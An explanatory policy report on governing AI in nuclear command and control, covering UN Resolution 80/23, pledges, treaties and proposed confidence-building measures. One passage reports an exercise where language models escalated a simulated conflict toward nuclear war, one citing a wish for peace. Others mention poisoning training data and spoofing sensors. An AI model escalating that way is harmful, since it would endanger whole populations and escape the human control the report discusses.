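# Governing AI in nuclear command and control: UN dialogue and confidence-building measures compared with binding treaties

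## AI in nuclear command systems and the instruments for limiting it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to use its nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Several are modernising their command systems and adding artificial intelligence (AI) to some parts, or studying where they could use it. None of the nine openly proposes to let a machine decide on a launch. The debate is mostly about the use of AI in the steps before that decision, and what kind of agreement could limit it. Some governments want the United Nations to build shared expectations gradually, others want a binding ban or moratorium, and several nuclear-armed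 states prefer national pledges and talks among themselves.

### From warning to launch order

Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the United States. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five functions the Pentagon assigns to the network: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and maintained. The hardware consists of sensors, command posts, communication links and the weapons themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put the network at 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Successive governments added these over decades.

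The network must always deliver a launch order from the president and never let a weapon go off without one. These requirements conflict because each extra safeguard against an unauthorised launch could also fail and block a genuine order.

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who later studied command systems, estimated in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) how long each step of a US launch decision would take if Russia fired missiles at the United States. In his timeline, an infrared satellite detects a rising missile's hot plume about one minute after launch and sends the data to warning teams at several headquarters. By the fourth minute, those teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about the ninth minute.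 The head of US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, then spends roughly a minute describing the threat and the possible responses.

The president now has until about the seventeenth minute to decide. Ordering a strike takes half a minute. The president picks an option and gives identification codes to the Pentagon's command centre. Officers there turn the choice into a coded message about half the length of a tweet and send it by the twentieth minute. Missile crews check the codes by the twenty-second minute, and land-based missiles leave their silos between then and the twenty-seventh. The first Russian warheads land between the twenty-seventh and thirtieth minutes. US submarines start firing between the thirty-fifth and fortieth minutes, and no missile can be recalled after launch.

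The United States checks a warning against two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so the second check comes while the president is already deliberating.

A president would have about seven minutes to decide, by Blair's figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, while the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three at best. None of these estimates is official, and all apply only to "launch under attack", which means firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. A president could instead wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike.

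A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in fifteen minutes, compared with thirty for one from Russian territory. Neighbouring countries can have almost no time to respond. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired fast cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*).

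The best-known false alarm in such a system happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new and partly automated satellite warning system. Shortly after midnight, his screens showed a US missile launch, and then four more, with a high reliability rating. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors because he did not trust the new system, the ground radars showed nothing, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

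People draw opposite lessons from this false alarm. Su and colleagues cite it to show how dangerous immature and poorly tested warning systems can be. Yet Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that engineers are now exploring AI for jobs such as telling solar reflections from real launches. Better software might well have prevented the alarm, but once it had sounded, the man who stopped it relied on some knowledge of how wars start, which no sensor had supplied.

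### Where AI is in use, and where it may go

NC3 has used automation from the start. Hays traces it to the 1950s, when the United States used large computers to turn radar data into tracks of approaching bombers. By the 1970s, US satellites were recognising missile plumes automatically. Such software is rule-based, meaning that people define in advance what counts as a launch. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can find out why, but the software copes badly with events its programmers did not foresee.

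In machine learning, by contrast, a program adjusts itself to a large set of examples until it can sort new cases, without anyone writing the rules. That suits messy data such as satellite images, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a recent and very large form of machine learning, and one model can summarise reports, answer questions and suggest plans. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, judged them unfit for nuclear decision-making, because they can produce false statements that sound confident and because nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but both weaknesses remain.

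Any limit has to account for these differences. A ban on "AI in NC3", read literally, could cover software in use since the Cold War, while a ban on language models alone would leave out machine learning in the sensors.

Discussion of AI in NC3 centres on strategic warning, decision support and targeting. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, found that the warning systems that identify a missile launch still rely on rules and pass their results to people for checking. Newer tools are appearing around them. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command, uses a program called Pathfinder to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the arms company Northrop Grumman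 was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss (Agahi, 2026).

Decision-support systems gather and interpret information for leaders or suggest options to them. Hays imagines something like a near-real-time war game, in which software models how a crisis could escalate and how an adversary might react to each move. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reported that Air Force and Space Force officers at a conference that year also spoke of AI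 that would help orders reach their destination quickly and securely, and of more routine help with maintenance and logistics.

In targeting, AI can help guide weapons and revise plans as targets move. Image-recognition software can pick out mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures. Much of this work happens outside NC3, but it affects how safe other states feel. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) describes a worry in China that US surveillance using AI could find Chinese launchers and submarines, threatening China's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government with that fear has a reason to prepare its forces to launch more quickly.

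Mishra and Reiner described the AI tools in NC3 as narrow and task-specific, though they saw adoption gaining momentum. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, with some progress in defending NC3 against cyberattack. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement came three months later, but it concerns a plan, as do most public statements by US officials on the subject.

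Even the United States, the most open of the nuclear-armed states, keeps its directives for certifying NC3 systems secret. Certification is the formal proof that a system will do exactly what it should. Hays asks how anyone could certify software that learns, and there is no public answer.

Yuan finds that China has declared an interest in using AI for early warning, command and control, and decision-making in both conventional and nuclear forces. Chinese analysts have also published warnings about poor data, cyberattacks and shorter decision times. China is building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues found no direct evidence that it uses AI. Saltini reported in February 2025 that Russia had made no official commitment to human control over nuclear use, although Russian experts broadly agreed that human judgement should stay central. Western analysts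 believe that Russia still keeps Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack kills the leadership, but it is uncertain how much of the system runs automatically. France and the United Kingdom committed to human control in a joint paper with the United States, but have published little about their systems.

### What could go wrong

An operator who tunes a detector to miss fewer real launches will get more false alarms, and vice versa. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, which is the main argument for using AI in warning systems. Su and colleagues add that fear of missing a stealthy attack may push states to automate faster.

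A deeper problem is the lack of training data on how nuclear wars start. Militaries have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so a program can learn to recognise a launch. It has far less data for judging whether a launch is the start of a war, because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attack. Developers can fill the gap with simulations, but then the program learns the assumptions of whoever wrote them. Language models have a broader knowledge of history and politics, but the results of using them are uncertain. Saltini cites an exercise in which five models tended to escalate a simulated conflict, and one model's output gave a wish for peace as the reason for its move towards nuclear war. Those models were from 2023, several generations behind today's, so the exercise is better evidence that such behaviour can occur than of how often it would occur now.

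An attacker could corrupt the data a system learns from, feed false signals to the sensors, or disrupt orders on their way to the forces. Cortino and Murphy note that a state might also mistake a cyberattack on part of its warning network for the first move of a nuclear strike, and might blame the wrong country.

People who work with a usually accurate machine tend to stop questioning it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. This over-reliance can develop without an attack or a technical fault. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that using AI in many parts of the command network at once may also give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them. A president could then keep full authority over a launch but still be choosing among options that software had shaped.

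AI could lengthen or shorten the time available for a decision. If AI confirms or dismisses a warning sooner, the president gains minutes, and Hays thinks more advisers could then join the discussion. But commanders might use the saved minutes to respond faster, particularly if they believe the other side is doing so.

### Pledges, resolutions and treaties

Governments have several instruments for limiting AI in nuclear command systems. These instruments differ in who takes part and in what happens when a participant breaks or leaves the arrangement.

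The simplest instrument is a unilateral pledge, in which one government states what it will or will not do. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Strategic Command repeated this in 2025 under a new president. Congress has gone part of the way towards domestic law by including in the defence act for 2025 a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Later administrations and Congresses can change these policies. A pledge can occasionally become a legal duty towards other states, but only if the government shows that it intends to be bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere,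 because they showed that intention.

A political declaration is the same kind of promise made by several governments together. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their paper on human control to a nuclear conference in 2022, and the presidents of the United States and China affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are only politically binding, so breaking one would damage a government's reputation but break no law. The scope of "human control" is also disputed.

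Confidence-building measures lower the risk that one state will misread another, usually without limiting weapons. Examples include advance notice of missile tests and hotlines between capitals. The term refers to a measure's function rather than its legal force, so states can establish one through an informal understanding or a treaty.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto, adopted Resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in NC3. Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations and do not legally bind even the states that vote for them. They can still gain some legal weight over time, because they may serve as evidence that a general rule is emerging, as the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court found that the Assembly's many resolutions against nuclear weapons had not established such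 a rule, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A resolution's legal weight therefore depends on which states vote for it as well as how many.

A treaty creates duties under international law, but only for states that consent to it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021 and bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it binds none of them. States can usually withdraw from a treaty. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A treaty still adds a duty that outlasts the government that signed it and, in many cases, agreed means of checking that others comply. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds the nuclear-armed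 states to keep a human in the loop.

Four forums come up repeatedly in the debate:

- The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All UN members belong to it, and each autumn it drafts resolutions for the Assembly to vote on.
- The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a standing body of 65 states, including all nine with nuclear weapons, that exists to negotiate treaties. It works by consensus and has not completed one since the 1990s.
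- The NPT review process brings that treaty's parties together about every five years, with preparatory meetings in between, to judge how well it is working. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.
- The P5 process is a series of mostly closed talks, begun in 2009, among the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

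Only the first two include all nine nuclear-armed states, and of those two, only the First Committee can adopt a text even if one of these states objects.

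## The case for building norms step by step through the UN

In October 2025 Mexico submitted a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, joined by Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as sponsors. The Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names ten more co-sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen states has nuclear weapons, although nuclear powers once tested theirs in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The committee approved the draft on 31 October, and the General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, described the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear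 command.

Supporters of gradual norm-building think nobody can currently make the nuclear-armed states accept a legal limit. They would rather get those states talking regularly at the UN, where others can question them, and let shared expectations develop from the talks.

### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, each with its own verb:

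- The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons.
- It "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines. These should say that NC3 systems with AI will stay under human control and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and should put that principle into practice. The same states should voluntarily tell "relevant forums" what they have done, "without prejudice to national security".
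- It "stresses" the urgent need to develop common understandings, confidence-building measures and other steps in existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
- It "decides" to put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, the eighty-first, which opened in September 2026.

The verbs get weaker as the requests get more specific. "Demands" is about as strong as Assembly language gets, and it goes with a principle that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already accepted in some form. For steps a government would have to take, such as publishing a doctrine, the sponsors chose "urges", and they qualified the request for reports twice. "Stresses" is not addressed to anyone in particular. None of these three verbs creates a legal duty. "Decides" does have an effect, because the Assembly controls its own agenda and could add the item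 even if the nuclear-armed states objected.

The call for published doctrines may also apply to only five of the nine nuclear-armed countries. The NPT defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that tested a weapon before 1967. If the Assembly used the term in this sense, its call excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Its demand for human control names no states and so covers all nine.

The sponsors did not ask for a ban or moratorium on AI in NC3, treaty negotiations, inspections or a deadline, and they did not define human control. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, supported the draft but pointed out that its wording does not necessarily rule out AI in nuclear command. The sponsors also did not request a meeting, whereas a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed, set up three days of informal talks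 in Geneva in 2026.

### Dialogue instead of direct constraints

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore see the resolution's modesty as its main strength. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (January 2026), they argue that imposing direct constraints on the nuclear-armed states would have been unrealistic, and that the sponsors instead made dialogue on the subject part of the UN's regular business. Every state can take part in that dialogue, and norms and confidence-building measures can develop gradually through it. Later talks can also refer to the resolution's demand for human control, although it is not binding.

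Four of the P5 voted against the text, which suggests to Mennesson and Harjani that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations that these governments wanted to avoid. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, similarly read the vote as an effort by the major nuclear-armed states to avoid future commitments that might limit them.

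This is fairly weak evidence. Governments also vote against texts they consider badly drafted or a waste of time. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have opposed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons for years, and the treaty has not changed their arsenals.

The abstentions are more encouraging for this position. On the same day, the Assembly voted on its yearly resolution supporting the TPNW, which passed by 119 to 45 with 12 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the First Committee. That resolution had almost exactly as many supporters as Resolution 80/23, but five times as many opponents. Governments that might have voted against the AI resolution mostly abstained. In the committee, all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, and Australia, another US ally, voted in favour.

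Some of these governments abstained on the resolution as a whole but supported parts of it when the committee voted on single paragraphs. Belgium, Canada and Japan supported the new agenda item, and Pakistan supported a paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions, intrusions and false outputs. A stronger text would probably have lost these votes. Agreement can be wider when nuclear weapons are not the subject. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the result for the companion resolution as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions.

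Another argument for UN dialogue is urgency, since talks can start now and a treaty cannot. Daryl Kimball noted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the last treaty capping US and Russian arsenals expired early in 2026. He also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

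### From an agenda item to a norm

The argument that a UN agenda item can change what a military does with its software depends on several steps, roughly in this order: the item stays on the agenda, and governments repeat their positions, settle on shared terms, report voluntarily on what they do, and agree on confidence-building measures. A legal rule might follow much later.

Keeping the item on the agenda is the easiest part. The Assembly added it for one session only, so supporters have to win a majority again each time, but no state has a veto. They won the vote on the paragraph that created the item by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The subject is more at risk from a shortage of money or attention. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, reported that the UN's cash crisis had forced delegations to weigh the cost of each resolution. They also reported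 that the United States called for votes on texts the committee had previously adopted by consensus, including one on preventing an arms race in space that had passed without a vote since 2020.

A recurring debate gives governments a reason to state their positions in public, even on a subject they prefer not to discuss. Reaching Critical Will lists fourteen states that explained their votes on Mexico's draft, including seven nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea). Diplomats can also quote a statement back at the government that made it. The sponsors did so in the preamble, where they cited the US and Chinese affirmation of November 2024 and the policy of France and the United Kingdom, and urged others to make similar declarations.

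But a government can read out the same prepared lines every autumn. It can also avoid discussing its own conduct by arguing about whether the UN should discuss the subject at all. The United States did this with the companion resolution. After voting for a similar text in 2024, it voted against the 2025 resolution and, as Bjertén and Varella recorded, called any UN attempt to decide where AI should go "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

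Repeating commitments to human control helps only if states come to mean the same thing by them, and so far they do not. The United States and China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom speak of human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which also covers the steps before a decision. The Assembly demanded human control over NC3 systems themselves. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of "human control" and "oversight" among the questions that states still have to settle in the talks. If diplomats choose a vague phrase because it is the only one everybody accepts, each government can say that it already complies.

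Voluntary reporting looks like the most fragile step in the chain. In a useful report, a state would disclose, for instance, which tasks it has closed to AI, or who must check a program's output before it reaches a leader. Governments keep such details secret, partly because an enemy could exploit them, and the resolution lets them withhold whatever they like on grounds of national security. If a state merely repeats a pledge, other states learn nothing new. If only some of the nine nuclear-armed states report in earnest, they give away more than their rivals do and may decide to stop. Starting with a short list of questions that all nine could answer without revealing how their systems work would lower that risk, but the resolution does not contain such a list.

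Reports would give other states something specific to ask about. Governments could then move to confidence-building measures such as notifications or regular contacts between experts. A UN committee can recommend these measures, but only the states concerned can operate them. For the measures to work, rivals have to take part at the same time and keep them going when relations are bad.

A legal rule is the most distant prospect. Opposition and abstentions weaken a resolution as evidence that such a rule exists, and 53 states opposed Resolution 80/23 or abstained. Supporters do not need a legal rule to make their case, because Mennesson and Harjani's claim extends only to norms and confidence-building measures.

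The steps also don't have to happen in strict order. China and the United States affirmed human control a year before the Assembly had any agenda item on it, and two governments can set up a hotline without agreeing on a definition. So a failure at one step, even voluntary reporting, would not have to stop the others, though without reporting it would be much harder for outsiders to tell whether the talks had changed anything.

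### The life cycle of a norm

Some research in international relations supports the idea that dialogue can lead to restraint. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its life cycle into three stages.

A norm emerges because particular people push for it. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention on the treatment of wounded soldiers. Campaigners like him, whom the two political scientists call norm entrepreneurs, need an organisation to work from and have to persuade governments one at a time. If they persuade enough of them, the norm "cascades", meaning that other governments adopt it quickly, often without any pressure at home, because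 they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. In the last stage people take the norm for granted, just as hardly anyone now disputes that armies should spare medics.

A norm cascade begins at a tipping point, which according to Finnemore and Sikkink rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach that point, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, when 20 states had granted it. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, again about a third, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that had taken up the treaty that December.

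It also matters which states adopt a norm, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and the United Kingdom were critical to the landmine ban because both produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The French and British decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped to start the cascade. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the landmine norm did even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

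Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes, well over a third of the UN's 193 members, the share that Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm usually needs before it spreads quickly. But most of the 118 states have no nuclear command system, so voting for the resolution did not require them to change anything about their armed forces. By contrast, governments that adopted women's suffrage had to let women vote, and those that gave up landmines had to do without a weapon. Only nine states have nuclear command systems. These nine are the critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, and none of them voted for the resolution.

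The position looks stronger if one counts declarations instead of votes. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) have said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although three of them voted against a demand that closely resembles their own policy. The narrow norm that no machine may decide on a launch therefore already has the support of critical states. The UN process could add a wider and more precise norm that also covers warning systems and decision support, and perhaps gain the support of a few more of the nine.

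India might be a candidate for a formal declaration. Patil and Rawat report that India told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military uses of AI, and they see little sign that it will automate its nuclear command soon. India would give up little at present by making a declaration. But Patil and Rawat also warn that a rigid doctrine is too risky for India while its rivals' positions on AI are shifting.

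Research on norms also suggests that a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons will spread more easily than a limit on software that merges sensor data or ranks a president's options. Finnemore and Sikkink review findings that norms do better when they are clear and specific, fit with older norms, and protect innocent people from bodily harm that has a short chain of cause and effect behind it. The ban meets all of these conditions. Cameroon's delegate put it in one sentence, which Acheson quotes: "No algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity." The limit on software is much harder to put into a sentence, and the path from such software to a mistaken launch is long and uncertain. The norm with the best prospects is therefore the one governments disagree about least, and it leaves out most of the contested uses of AI.

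None of this is a forecast, because Finnemore and Sikkink offered the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis, had no theory of why norms tip, and stressed that many never do. They mention the campaign against alcohol, which failed even though many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. Eighty years would be far too slow for a technology that changes within months, but the landmine campaign shows that norms don't always take that long.

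Norms can also weaken, as the one against landmines now shows. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty in 2025, citing defence needs and the threat from Russia, while Ukraine declared its obligations suspended (Bjertén and Varella). The norm still has broad support, and 159 states voted in December for the resolution backing the treaty. But it weakened among governments that felt directly threatened, and governments also think about their nuclear forces largely in terms of threats.

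### States without nuclear weapons

The gradual approach gives a large role to countries that have no nuclear weapons. The main reason they should have a say in how others run theirs is that they would suffer from a mistake. Fallout and the wider effects of a nuclear war would reach beyond the states fighting it. The members of the TPNW told the First Committee in October 2025 that nuclear weapons put the security of all states at risk, including those that reject them. South Africa also called it unjustifiable that most states, which have bound themselves not to acquire these weapons, should have to bear the consequences of their use.

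Some non-nuclear states also have a more specific interest, because nuclear-armed states have promised to help them if they are threatened. According to Patil and Rawat, non-nuclear states that favour disarmament argue that outsiders can hardly verify how far AI has entered nuclear command systems, and that this creates new problems for such promises. The nuclear-armed states can discuss AI among themselves whenever they wish, but it was Mexico that put the issue on the General Assembly's agenda.

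Sceptics reply that countries without nuclear weapons have nothing to trade. In arms control, one side usually gives up a weapon or a secret because the other does the same. Mexico has no nuclear command system to restrict, so a concession to Mexico would not make the United States safer from Russia or China. Countries like Mexico could in theory threaten to leave the NPT, which the P5 would strongly oppose, but few would risk that over software in a warning centre.

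This is right about bargaining, and it is a good reason to doubt that the First Committee could produce detailed limits on its own. But norms rest on governments' wish to avoid disapproval, and for that the number of states watching does matter. How much it matters to a great power is less clear. Finnemore and Sikkink note that international organisations may have some leverage over weak states, but campaigners can rarely coerce powerful ones and have to rely on persuasion.

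The sceptics' reply also overlooks the allies. Canada has no nuclear weapons, but it runs NORAD with the United States, and some of the new AI tools for warning are coming into use there. Unlike Mexico, Canada can ask questions about that software and possibly set conditions for it. In the committee, it abstained on the resolution but voted to keep the subject on the agenda. A few votes from governments like Canada's would matter more to the sponsors than another dozen from states with no part in any nuclear command system.

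## The confidence-building measures proposed

The General Assembly called for confidence-building measures (CBMs) on AI in nuclear command but did not work out their content. Most of the concrete ideas come from research institutes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that cooperation may have better prospects on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than elsewhere in AI or nuclear policy, because concern about AI has given diplomacy some momentum while traditional arms control has stalled.

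Confidence-building measures are harder to verify for software than for missile launches. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have told each other in advance about launches of long-range missiles, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) counts such notices among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk. The other side can check a notice by watching the launch, but it cannot watch a program running in a command bunker, so it has to rely much more on what it is told.

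The proposals for AI fall into five groups, according to whether a government would declare a policy, inform other states about its systems, communicate with them during an incident, practise with them beforehand, or refrain from interfering with their command systems.

### An exercise with officials and AI researchers

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) contains a long list of confidence-building measures drawn up for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the work, which included roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise, BOUNDAR(ies), in which players talked through a fictional crisis.

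The players advised a national leader in a crisis involving four fictional countries. The designers introduced AI in stages. In the first rounds, the players decided whether to adopt it, then faced an adversary trying to match and outdo them. In later rounds, the designers merged several data streams into one, fed it into a decision-support program, put that program under attack, and finally added targeting. The players' reactions depended a good deal on the AI's task. Most had few problems with "CasX", an algorithm for reducing casualties, but "DialY", which analysed the risk of escalation, was much more controversial.

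Senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office took part in the project, along with leading AI researchers, particularly in AI safety. The organisers kept names and employers confidential and did not say how many people took part. They wanted to include Chinese and Russian views, but wrote that both governments had largely avoided such discussions. The project's confidence-building measures are therefore mostly ideas that Americans would like their rivals to accept.

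The players trusted human sources more than the software, the reverse of the automation bias that many experts fear. Some were still willing to leave the AI systems running during the crisis to test their accuracy, but did not want to act on the results. In a real command centre, officers might find it hard to ignore a warning, even from a system that was officially on trial.

Officials and researchers also misunderstood each other. The researchers questioned whether the systems in the scenarios were realistic, while the policy experts could not judge. Both groups talked about "explainability", but the researchers meant technical methods for tracing how a model reaches a result, while the policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the process to them. If people misunderstand each other in a friendly exercise, rival governments will probably do so in a crisis, so they may need to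 agree on some vocabulary before attempting anything more ambitious.

Wehsener and colleagues sorted the participants' ideas into four categories: limits on using AI in certain military systems, standards for safety and responsible use, crisis communication, and education and knowledge sharing. They then placed the ideas on twelve scales, each running from a version that takes little effort and international cooperation to one that takes a lot of both. At the easy end of the scale for communication channels, a US ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon. At the hard end, the US president discusses the incident with the Russian and Chinese leaders on a multilateral hotline.

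The scales rank the measures by difficulty, without numerical scores, and not by how much danger each would remove. A government could therefore put great effort into a CBM that removes little danger. It helps to ask what the other side would learn from each measure, how much secrecy it would require governments to give up, and how a dishonest government could misuse it.

### Declaring and informing

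The simplest measure is for each nuclear-armed government to publish its doctrine on human control. Contributors to War on the Rocks, a US website on security policy, proposed a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers. It would not be legally binding or require them to give up any capability, and they could revise it as the technology changed. Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also proposed that nuclear-armed states outline their strategies for AI in nuclear command and control, perhaps with an endorsement from the UN Security Council.

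More governments are making such statements. Russia had made no official commitment of this kind in early 2025, but in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference it gave human judgment a "decisive role" in nuclear matters. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the report in a speech for the association in July 2026.

A published doctrine shows other states what a government is willing to be held to in public. It reveals nothing about the government's software, so publishing it gives away almost no secrets. This also makes a doctrine easy to abuse, because a government that planned to automate more of its command system could publish the same reassurance as one that did not. In the tabletop exercise, some players suggested telling the adversary that their own AI systems were still at the research stage, a message that would sound equally reassuring if it were false.

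Others learn more from a doctrine if it makes claims about an arrangement that could later be shown to be false. Kimball gave the example of a rule that early-warning AI software must stay physically disconnected from launch authority. If a government published that rule and a leak or a former official contradicted it, the government would have to explain the discrepancy.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to go further and report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and the precautions they take. In his speech, he proposed that they report to a standing UN group of governmental experts and discuss further limits there. In September, Kimball (2026) added in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that independent auditors should check whether militaries follow best practice. He did not say who the auditors would be or what they could see, and a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely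 to let foreigners inspect its command software.

The group would learn which tasks involve AI, how engineers test it and what protects against its failures. No other measure here would require the sender to disclose as much secret information. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's study saw a similar dilemma in sharing test methods. Better testing makes a rival's nuclear systems more reliable, which lowers the risk of war for everybody, but it can also help the rival build better military AI. The technical participants thought states could agree on common standards without revealing sensitive methods.

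A list of excluded uses would pose less of a security risk, because knowing where a state does not use AI is of little help to a hacker. Kimball suggested that AI-assisted software should not select targets for nuclear war plans, or choose new targets once a nuclear war had begun. But other states would have no easy way to check such a list.

Governments can abuse any of these reports by leaving out the awkward parts or exaggerating their abilities to impress an enemy. They can also use questions about other countries' reports to gather intelligence. Reporting under the treaty that bans biological weapons has been patchy, and Puscas notes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that even honest errors caused by haste or poor coordination between agencies can damage trust in the whole process.

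### Communicating and practising

Su and colleagues recommend adapting existing crisis hotlines to AI and perhaps opening separate ones, which they think could be particularly useful between India and Pakistan. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The two sides of a hotline still have to decide what to say on it. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin proposes dedicated procedures for AI-related incidents and advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

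Under a notification procedure, one military's duty centre would tell the other's that an AI-assisted system had malfunctioned or behaved unexpectedly, and what its forces were doing in response. The United States and Russia already have centres that could serve as a model. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the original planners wanted these centres to keep watch around the clock and exchange information on actions the other side could misinterpret.

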